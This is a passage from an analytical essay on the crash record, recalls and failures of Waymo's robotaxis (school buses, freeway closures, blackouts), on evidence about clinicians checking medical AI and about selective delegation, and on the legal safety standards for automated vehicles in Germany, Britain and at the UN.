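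The 95% figure depends on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and three for its own cars. Under the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its rates, the plausible range for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8. If we treat the human benchmark as certain, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

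Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but anyone can download the list of crashes and check them. Its overall reduction in injury crashes also nearly matches the institute's 81%, although the two methods differ a good deal. The results are further apart in San Francisco, where the reduction is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by the institute's. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark is raised by its correction for unreported crashes and the extra weight it gives busy districts. Austin no longer looks like an exception, since Waymo's injury crash rate there is 84% below the human rate after 21 million miles.

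Some of the limits matter more than the choice of benchmark. Waymo pools the results from all its software versions, so the average could hide a recent deterioration. The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk ones, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Neither Waymo nor the institute includes freeways, so the 95% reduction that Waymo cites in an argument about freeway driving comes from other roads.

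### What can be concluded about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. It has driven close to the 275 million miles needed to show that its cars are no deadlier than the average driver, but that figure assumes no deaths over those miles.

In the institute's study, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, they would have been in roughly six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's three or so serious crashes include any fatal ones, although the company leaves out cases for which it hasn't yet obtained a police report.

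If none of the three was fatal, cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had only a 0.25% chance of having so few fatal crashes. With one fatal crash the chance would be about 1.7%, and with three it would be 15%, which is too high to be convincing evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. Waymo's cars are therefore probably less deadly than average human drivers on city streets, but it would be wrong to apply the 95% reduction to deaths.

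Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the common-sense point that driverless cars avoid many of the usual causes of road deaths, such as speeding, drunk driving and phone use. However, the test can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

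### Stopped school buses

A driver behind a stopped school bus infers that a child may step out from in front of it, and waits even if the road looks empty. According to the recall report NHTSA published, Waymo's cars often stopped too, but then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Claims Journal reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street.

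Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a Santa Monica school zone, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators are examining that crash, and no one has reported that it involved the fault behind the recall.

Waymo said it had installed new software on every affected car by November 17, 2025, and filed the recall that December. The regulator's query into the fix covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the November date, so the fix was incomplete. It may still have helped, because Waymo's mileage was growing quickly and school districts had started looking for violations, and both could have raised the share of incidents recorded after the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's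 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, a later change may have worked. To judge each update, the regulator needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, and what share they passed.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Within months, some of its cars were driving into construction zones. A human driver who sees cones across a lane infers that people may be working behind them, and one who ends up behind the cones by mistake slows down and looks for a way out.

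In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19, according to The Washington Times (2026). On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo suspended freeway service the next day (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*) and recalled 3,871 cars.

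NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause suggests that a car could detect a closure and still rank it below something less important, such as a gap in traffic, because the software lacked a good estimate of what driving into the closure might do.

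Waymo began installing software on June 16 that was meant to keep cars out of freeway construction zones and detect when they were already in one, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Freeway service resumed later in the year. Citing the next recall, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

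On November 6 a Waymo car also tried to overtake police on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It has since recalled all 4,488 of its cars over a problem with closed lanes, and for now the only remedy is to keep them off freeways. A second recall on the same day covered cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed that problem before it filed the notice.

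None of the 11 autumn incidents led to a collision or an injury, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk is low. If each had a 24% chance of hurting someone, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody would be hurt in any of them. Some of the cars entered the same closure together, so the incidents were not all independent and the evidence is weaker still.

### Maps, limits and remote staff

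Waymo's cars work without general intelligence partly because the company keeps them away from situations that need it. They drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped and that, in California, the state has approved. In a filing with the state's utilities commission, Waymo said the Department of Motor Vehicles had expanded the company's permitted area in November 2025 to include San Diego and Sacramento.

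After a failure, operating limits can also compensate for an ability the car lacks. On faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A person who can't see the road under moving water usually infers that it may be deep and turns back. In April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo Suspends Freeway Service After New Software Glitch*. While engineers worked on a permanent repair, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA.

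These limits are cheap and quick to impose, and they work even if the software can't recognize floodwater, but someone has to predict where the danger will be. In May, another empty Waymo came to a flooded road in Atlanta and stopped there, according to Quartz (2026). A planned road closure should be easier to map than a flash flood, so the repeated freeway failures are harder to excuse.

When a car can't interpret a scene, it can ask a remote human agent for information, but the software still does the steering. Waymo credits this arrangement with helping it expand safely. The crash figures therefore measure the car and its human helpers together, which is fair because the whole service affects passengers and pedestrians. An agent can help only if the software registers that something is wrong, and only if the answer is right and arrives in time. In Austin, an agent wrongly told a car that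 it was not looking at an active school bus. San Francisco's blackout showed that answers can also arrive too late.

### When the safe stop becomes the hazard

If help doesn't arrive, the car stops as a last resort. That is usually sensible for one car on a quiet street, but many cars stopping at once can block streets for everyone else.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over much of the city. Drivers who see a dark signal infer that the power is out and treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's software contained the same rule, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer. Cars stood in junctions and added to congestion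 until Waymo suspended service. The reported harm was blocked traffic and stranded passengers. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less delay.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and 20 remote agents, each of whom takes a minute to answer a request. On a normal day, each moving car requests help once every 100 minutes. The agents get about 10 requests a minute, which they can easily handle, and about 10 cars are waiting at any moment.

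In a blackout, each moving car sends a request once every 20 minutes. The agents can still answer only 20 requests a minute, enough to keep 400 cars moving (400 / 20 = 20), so the other 600 are stopped. A fivefold increase in requests per moving car therefore produces a sixtyfold increase in stopped cars.

The earlier formula for unfamiliar cases treated *f*, the share of detected cases that the fallback handles properly, as fixed, but in a blackout *f* drops sharply just as unfamiliar cases become common. Human drivers avoid this bottleneck because each one decides alone. A company can hire more agents, but it would have to pay most of them to sit idle on ordinary days. It is better to reduce how often the cars need an agent, provided that they can correctly handle the extra cases on their own.

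Waymo points out that its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits one of its stationary cars. They don't cover delays, such as an ambulance arriving late because robotaxis are blocking a junction.

A safe stop can also injure somebody directly. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then moved to the next step of its safety routine, pulling over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. A person who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would have suspected she was under the car.

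California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Federal regulators later found that the company had not fully reported the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

Cruise had published its own favourable comparison with human ride-hail drivers. In the institute's data, its driverless cars were in 38 police-reportable crashes in 2023, and Waymo's were in 16. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it had released too little mileage data. They warn that their results for Waymo may not apply to other companies. A regulator that treated "driverless cars" as one technology in 2023 would have credited Cruise with Waymo's record, and could make the same mistake with any newcomer today.

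### Can these systems reason about the unexpected?

Missy Cummings objects that driverless cars lack the reasoning people use to fill in what they can't see, and her objection applies even if the cars rarely crash. In an unfamiliar scene, the driver has to act on a guess about something the sensors can't measure, such as why the police car ahead is zigzagging. People make that guess from their experience of the world, and Cummings argues that a machine can't get it from statistical estimates. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 article for IEEE Spectrum, she wrote that for AI in general, estimating probabilities is not the same as exercising judgment under uncertainty. She raised the problem of unusual conditions again in 2026, when she talked to Physics Today about the cars that stalled during the blackout.

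The traffic break is the best example for her side. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the journalist Mack Hogan describes meeting one soon after he moved to California. It confused him, because he had never heard of the manoeuvre and no rule of the road had prepared him for it. But he slowed down and stayed behind the police, reasoning that an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. Hogan argues that driving is largely social behaviour, full of waves, glances and improvised turns, and he expects Waymo to learn it "recall by recall".

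That expectation may be too optimistic. A person who has worked out how to handle one traffic disruption can handle the next, even if it looks different. If Waymo's software has to learn each variation separately, as KataGo had to with its weak positions, Waymo could need a very large number of recalls. The freeway closures look like this kind of failure, since cars entered closed lanes again after an update meant to prevent it. The school bus incidents are a less clear example.

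There is a reasonable case for the opposite reading. School buses, cones and police hand signals are in every driver's handbook, and an engineer can write tests for all of them. The recall reports describe priorities that the software ranked badly and construction zones that it failed to recognize, and engineers have ways of working on both. Waymo argues that its cars now meet so many difficult scenes, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, that their crash rates couldn't be so low if the cars handled those scenes poorly. This is persuasive for scenes that are common across millions of miles and end in a crash when the car gets them wrong, but it has little bearing on a scene that arises once in ten million miles, or on a mistake where the car happens to hit nobody.

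General intelligence also doesn't guarantee good driving. Five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin on the same morning as the Waymo, though presumably most of them recognized it as a school bus. People mostly crash because they are drunk, tired, impatient or distracted, and understanding the scene doesn't prevent those failures. Driverless cars avoid most of them but add a smaller number of strange ones.

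On city streets, Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Failures of reasoning would have to cause another 55 serious crashes over the same distance to cancel that gain, and the known failures have caused almost no injuries. Cummings may well be right about how these systems work, but taking them off those streets would probably hurt more people than it protected.

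The same answer doesn't work for freeways. Neither safety record covers them, the same failure returned after a repair, and a car that enters a closed lane at speed could kill several workers at once. The answer also doesn't settle what happens as fleets grow, because the blackout showed that the harm from many stopped cars can increase much faster than their number. California's order is about right. It leaves the cars on the streets where their record is strong, and keeps them off freeways until Waymo shows that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

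## Whether a person should check the system: evidence from medicine

The remote agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin was there to catch the car's mistakes. Medicine relies on the same kind of safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone uses it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

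If a doctor checks the software's output, patients can benefit from it now while the doctor supplies the understanding it lacks. This compromise between deploying and waiting works only if the doctor mostly overrules the software when it is wrong and accepts its output when it is right. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively.

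### When a second opinion makes things worse

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a second opinion can add, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a piece of software each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If the doctor flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If the software then flags the same patient using different evidence, the chance rises to 83%.

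Now suppose the doctor and the software both reacted to the same shadow on an X-ray. The second flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flag as independent will believe the chance is 83%. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. MYCIN's formula produced the same error whenever two rules relied on the same laboratory report.

Amin and colleagues work out when the mistake matters. They define *overlap*, λ, as the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. Let *h* be the precision of the person's evidence, *m* the precision of the machine's, and *p* the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, such as how common the disease is. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so more precise evidence leaves less error.) When the task is to estimate a quantity, the expected squared errors are:

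- Person alone: 1 / (p + h)
- Machine alone: 1 / (p + m)
- Person using the machine: 1 / T + 2λm / T², where T = p + h + m

In the last formula, 1 / T is the error if the two sets of evidence were completely separate. The rest is the penalty for overlap. It grows with λ because the machine then has less to add and the person counts more of the evidence twice. With *p* and *h* both set to 1, the errors are:

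| Overlap | Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Person using the machine | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (0.67) | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 | Person alone |
| Moderate (0.67) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Person using the machine |
| Moderate (0.67) | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | Machine alone |
| Severe (0.85) | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.53 | Person alone |
| Severe (0.85) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Either one alone |
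| Severe (0.85) | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Machine alone |

With moderate overlap, a weak machine does slight harm, a better one helps, and a very good one does best without the person. The machine should work alone above the *automation threshold*, a precision of about 1.10, which is somewhat better than the person's. With severe overlap, the partnership is never the best choice, and whichever of the two is better should work alone.

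In this example, overlap is moderate between 0.5 and 0.75 and severe above 0.75. Below 0.5, even a weak machine helps the person, but a strong enough machine still does better alone than with the person unless there is no overlap.

The threshold exists only because the person combines the evidence badly. Someone who correctly discounted the evidence they share with the machine would always do at least as well as the machine alone, however good it became. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training software to predict what doctors miss, and training doctors to recognise when the software is repeating what they already know. Either would keep the partnership worthwhile for longer.

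This is a theoretical result about one kind of mistake, and the researchers leave measuring the overlap in real medical tasks to future work. It still gives some practical guidance. A doctor who has examined the patient probably has evidence that the software lacks, while a radiologist looking at the same image as the software may have very little extra evidence.

### People and AI together in experiments

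*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

When people working alone were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

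In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, having people check the AI's answers lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. Both tasks used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI system with 73% accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. The pooled results are compatible with both this explanation and correlation neglect.

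For a hospital that has no AI yet, the most important comparison is between doctors using the software and doctors working alone, and it favours introducing the software with a doctor in charge. A hospital that permanently requires a doctor's approval should compare doctors using the software with the software alone, because the requirement may reduce accuracy.

The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems they tested are now old. Participants ranged from doctors to people doing paid online tasks. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are weak evidence about other ways of sharing the work. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

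Practice may help if people find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the pooled results and finds that most of the studies left out features that would help participants learn. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that gave participants feedback on outcomes. Explanations were associated with better results when participants also received feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

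Such feedback is slow in cancer screening, where a radiologist may not learn about a missed tumour for two years. It may also be less effective than hoped. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* states in its subtitle that physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions".

### Doctors who followed a failing classifier

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one should reject it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied how well doctors resist this bias. They made a classifier worse while the doctors were using it.

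The researchers recruited 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from a system that had supposedly achieved 96% accuracy in testing. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that nine were right for the first ten recordings, six for the next ten, five for the third ten, and none for the last ten.

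A random half of the participants saw each recommendation before answering. The other half had to answer first and could then change their answer. Requiring people to answer first, a technique called cognitive forcing, is supposed to keep them thinking for themselves.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of recordings to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the system was always wrong in the last block, so participants gave the same wrong answer as the system on about 42% of those recordings.

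Some of those answers would have been wrong even without the system. But in the group that answered first, initial accuracy did not decline significantly from block to block. These participants could still do the task, but on balance they made their answers worse after seeing the recommendation. They scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, and no evidence that it helps.

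Few participants noticed that the system had become less reliable. Six mentioned it unprompted, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt their own judgment instead of the system.

In the last block, the visual display came from a different recording than the sound, which made the task harder than ordinary practice. The researchers can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the bad advice. However, final answers were also less accurate than unassisted ones in the two middle blocks, where sound and display matched. The experiment was easier than practice in other ways, since nobody was tired or had a waiting room full of patients.

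In the first block, the system was 90% accurate, but participants using it scored only 81%. Human checking reduced accuracy while the system worked well, and only partly protected against errors once it failed.

Telling doctors to be more sceptical could lead them to reject correct advice instead of accepting wrong advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes doctors dismissing correct advice because it conflicts with their first impression. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary that lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The participants in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they liked and were free to disagree with the system. They mainly lacked knowledge of it, because what they had been told about its accuracy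 was no longer true.

An individual doctor would struggle to notice that kind of change, because they have only a few cases to judge from and often can't quickly learn the right answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share the responsibility, using tools that track a system's results across many patients. With such tools, a hospital might notice a sudden rise in abnormal heart sounds within days.

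### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could identify which scans needed both. The software sent each scan to one or two radiologists, depending on the estimated risk, and marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

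The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. This rate is a good test of whether the software sent dangerous scans to too few readers or made the remaining reader careless, because cancers missed for either reason could later appear as interval cancers.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
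|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at tumour stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

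The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate with AI support up to 20% higher than the standard rate. The rate with AI support was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, but the number needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found roughly 340 cancers and missed 82, while standard screening found about 260 and missed 93. The AI group thus had nearly 80 more cancers detected but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers in the next round, and finding them early could save lives. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Two years of follow-up is too short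 to distinguish these groups, and the trial did not test whether fewer women die.

AI support also reduced screen readings by about 44%, according to earlier results from the trial. Even if the extra detections turned out to have little benefit, cutting readings this much without missing additional dangerous cancers would be a large gain where radiologists are scarce.

MASAI shows that people and AI together can beat a demanding human comparator in ordinary practice, which the average from the laboratory experiments might lead one to doubt. One plausible reason is that the software directed the radiologists' attention to the scans most likely to need it, as well as giving them advice. The trial doesn't show that AI can read mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. It also combined two uses of AI, sorting the scans and marking suspicious areas, so its results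 don't separate their effects.

### Systems that report alone

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis on its own, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

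Before the trial that led to the authorisation, the developers agreed that the system had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. In 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it detected 87% and cleared 91%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate started at about 82%, so the best estimate met the 85% target, but the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true rate did.

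The trial compared the system with fixed targets and an expert reading of more detailed images, so it did not show that the software beats an ophthalmologist. It did not need to, because many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, and for them the alternative is no examination. The limits on the software's use also made it safer to let it work without a person checking each result. It screens one group of patients for one disease, and a specialist examines everyone it refers. Only the patients it clears depend entirely on its result, and they are due for another test a year later.

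The Berlin company Vara announced on September 2, 2026 that it had received European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it (Vara, 2026). At least one radiologist still reads every scan that the software does not classify as clearly normal. The certificate covers organised population screening and, according to The Next Web, excludes women with symptoms. Vara has not named the body that assessed the software.

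Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the potential saving is large. The company does not expect programmes to switch immediately, since they have to follow national guidelines.

The evidence that Vara cites most prominently is its PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. As The Next Web points out, people were still reading the scans, and radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. PRAIM is good evidence that the software is useful to radiologists, but it did not test the software on scans that no radiologist sees, so it is much weaker evidence about cancers in those scans.

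Vara addresses this uncertainty with a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks changes in each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the numbers move outside set limits. The doctors in the heart-sound study lacked this kind of check across many patients. It should catch a sudden failure, such as one caused by a new scanner.

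A small decline would be much harder to detect. Suppose a site screens 10,000 women a year and finds 60 cancers. That number typically varies by about eight through chance alone, so nobody would notice if the software began to miss three more. The missed cancers would appear later as interval cancers, and it could take years to collect enough of them to show a pattern.

The legal scholar Nicholson Price has proposed that regulators test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians and that experts then audit random samples of its work, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Testing the software the way hospitals will use it is sensible and would have closed the gap in Vara's evidence. But random audits can easily miss rare errors. If one cleared scan in 2,000 contains a visible cancer, an expert who rereads 500 cleared scans will probably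 find none. A programme could learn more by regularly testing the software on old scans with known cancers and by checking, after every interval cancer, whether the software had cleared the earlier scan.

### Passing on the difficult cases

The computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in *Beyond Assistance* (2025) that radiologists and AI should have separate roles instead of both interpreting the same scan. They proposed, among other things, that AI report some scans alone and doctors handle the ones that need their judgment. This avoids both correlation neglect and automation bias on the cases that only one of them reads. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest that AI should do only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. Only three of the experiments they found had divided the work in advance, and the average gain in those three, 0.22 standard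 deviations, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Someone or something has to decide which cases go where. In *selective delegation*, the system handles the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to a person. Let *c* be the share of cases the system keeps, *a* its accuracy on those cases, and *r* the accuracy of the human reviewers on the rest. The overall accuracy is:

c × a + (1 − c) × r

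*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to audits of hospital records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems answered 750 such questions and gave its confidence in each answer. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence level below which a clinician would take over, and the other half to test it. They required 95% statistical confidence that overall accuracy was at least 76%.

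Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 72.5% of cases when it worked alone on the first half. In the second half, it kept 264 of the 375 cases and passed the other 111 (29.6%) to clinicians. It was right in about 221 of the cases it kept, or 84%. The researchers assumed that clinicians would be right in 90% of the cases passed to them, which adds about 100 correct answers and brings overall accuracy to 85.6%. If the system had passed on the same number of cases at random, overall accuracy would have been about 78%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right cases to pass on.

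| System | Accuracy alone | Share passed to clinicians | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 was as accurate as Sonnet 5 on its own, but its confidence predicted its mistakes less well, so clinicians would have had to review a third more cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and none separated its good answers from its bad ones well enough. It could meet the target only by passing every case to clinicians, which would save them no work.

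The weak point is the assumption that clinicians are right 90% of the time, which nobody measured. The cases that reach them are likely to be harder than average, and reviewers who see the system's answer may be swayed by it, like the participants in the heart-sound study. Chatrath and colleagues calculated that reviewers' accuracy could fall to 68% with Sonnet 5 and 81% with GPT-5.4 before each system missed the 76% target, so a system that chooses well which cases to refer also depends less on its reviewers' accuracy. A hospital might reasonably demand far more than 76%, but on these assumptions no policy could exceed 90%, because the reviewers would be wrong in one case out of ten.

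Other signals can also identify likely errors, sometimes better than a system's stated confidence. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* examines two models that use ultrasound to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. On noisy or unusual images, the models tended to give a normal-looking value regardless of the patient's condition, which could hide a failing heart. The researchers used the models' internal representations of the images to identify records likely to produce errors. Accuracy improved when the system gave no estimate for those records.

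Before a hospital lets any system handle cases alone, it needs evidence about the answers that no person will check. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, show how the amount of evidence limits how much can be delegated. Their method has experts grade a sample of a system's answers, then chooses the rule that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate below 5% with high confidence. On questions about financial reports, it could release only 2.5% of answers at first. As the experts graded more answers, the share rose to 24% without any change to the system, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. A hospital using this method would start with doctors checking nearly every case and hand over more only as their checks accumulated.

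## The standards that law and the public set

A hospital that lets software handle some cases alone can choose its own limit on errors. Governments have to set that limit for everyone on public roads, including people who will never ride in a driverless car. Different governments have turned "better than a human" into very different rules.

### How legal systems write the rule

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts to write ethical rules for automated driving. A former constitutional judge led the group, which included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the head of the national consumer federation and a bishop. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that licensing such systems is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If a system meets that condition, the risks engineers can't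 remove are no reason to keep it off the road. The commission said that introducing such systems might even be a moral duty, but it opposed forcing anyone to use them.

The licensing body needs only a promise of less harm, so it can act before anyone has driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed for proof. But the commission didn't specify which human drivers it meant, how large the reduction should be or what evidence would support the promise. Its rules were also only advice. In August 2017 the government adopted a plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

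Britain set a more demanding standard. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the government can authorise any vehicle.

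In June 2026, the UK government published a draft standard for self-driving vehicles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft would require the vehicles to match careful and competent drivers, but not to exceed them. Any comparison with people should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Consultation closed on September 9, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), and the final version will need Parliament's approval. The trade body ITS UK supported the draft.

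People never agreed much on how safe the vehicles should be. The law commissions that reviewed the subject for the government proposed three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. When a previous government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

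The British draft sets no numerical target, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions. The department argues that early fleets will be too small to provide enough data, and that collision figures arrive too late to help with the first authorisation. Assessors would instead judge whether the vehicle stays under control, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, interacts well with other road users and adapts to conditions. Britain's driving test agency has already adapted its examiners' framework for this purpose.

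Behaviour tests can catch faults that crash rates miss, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus. But the department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers in tests will be as safe as those drivers on the road. This assumption is safer for learner drivers than for software, so assessors would need to test far more unusual scenes than a driving examiner does and rely more on monitoring after release. The Act requires the transport secretary to assess the fleet's performance every year.

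The UN's rules use nearly the same standard of comparison as Britain's, but the treaty's members could still block them after the vote in June 2026. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months. It could therefore take effect in early 2027. Manufacturers would then have to fit their vehicles with data recorders and pass audits of how they manage safety, as UN News reported.

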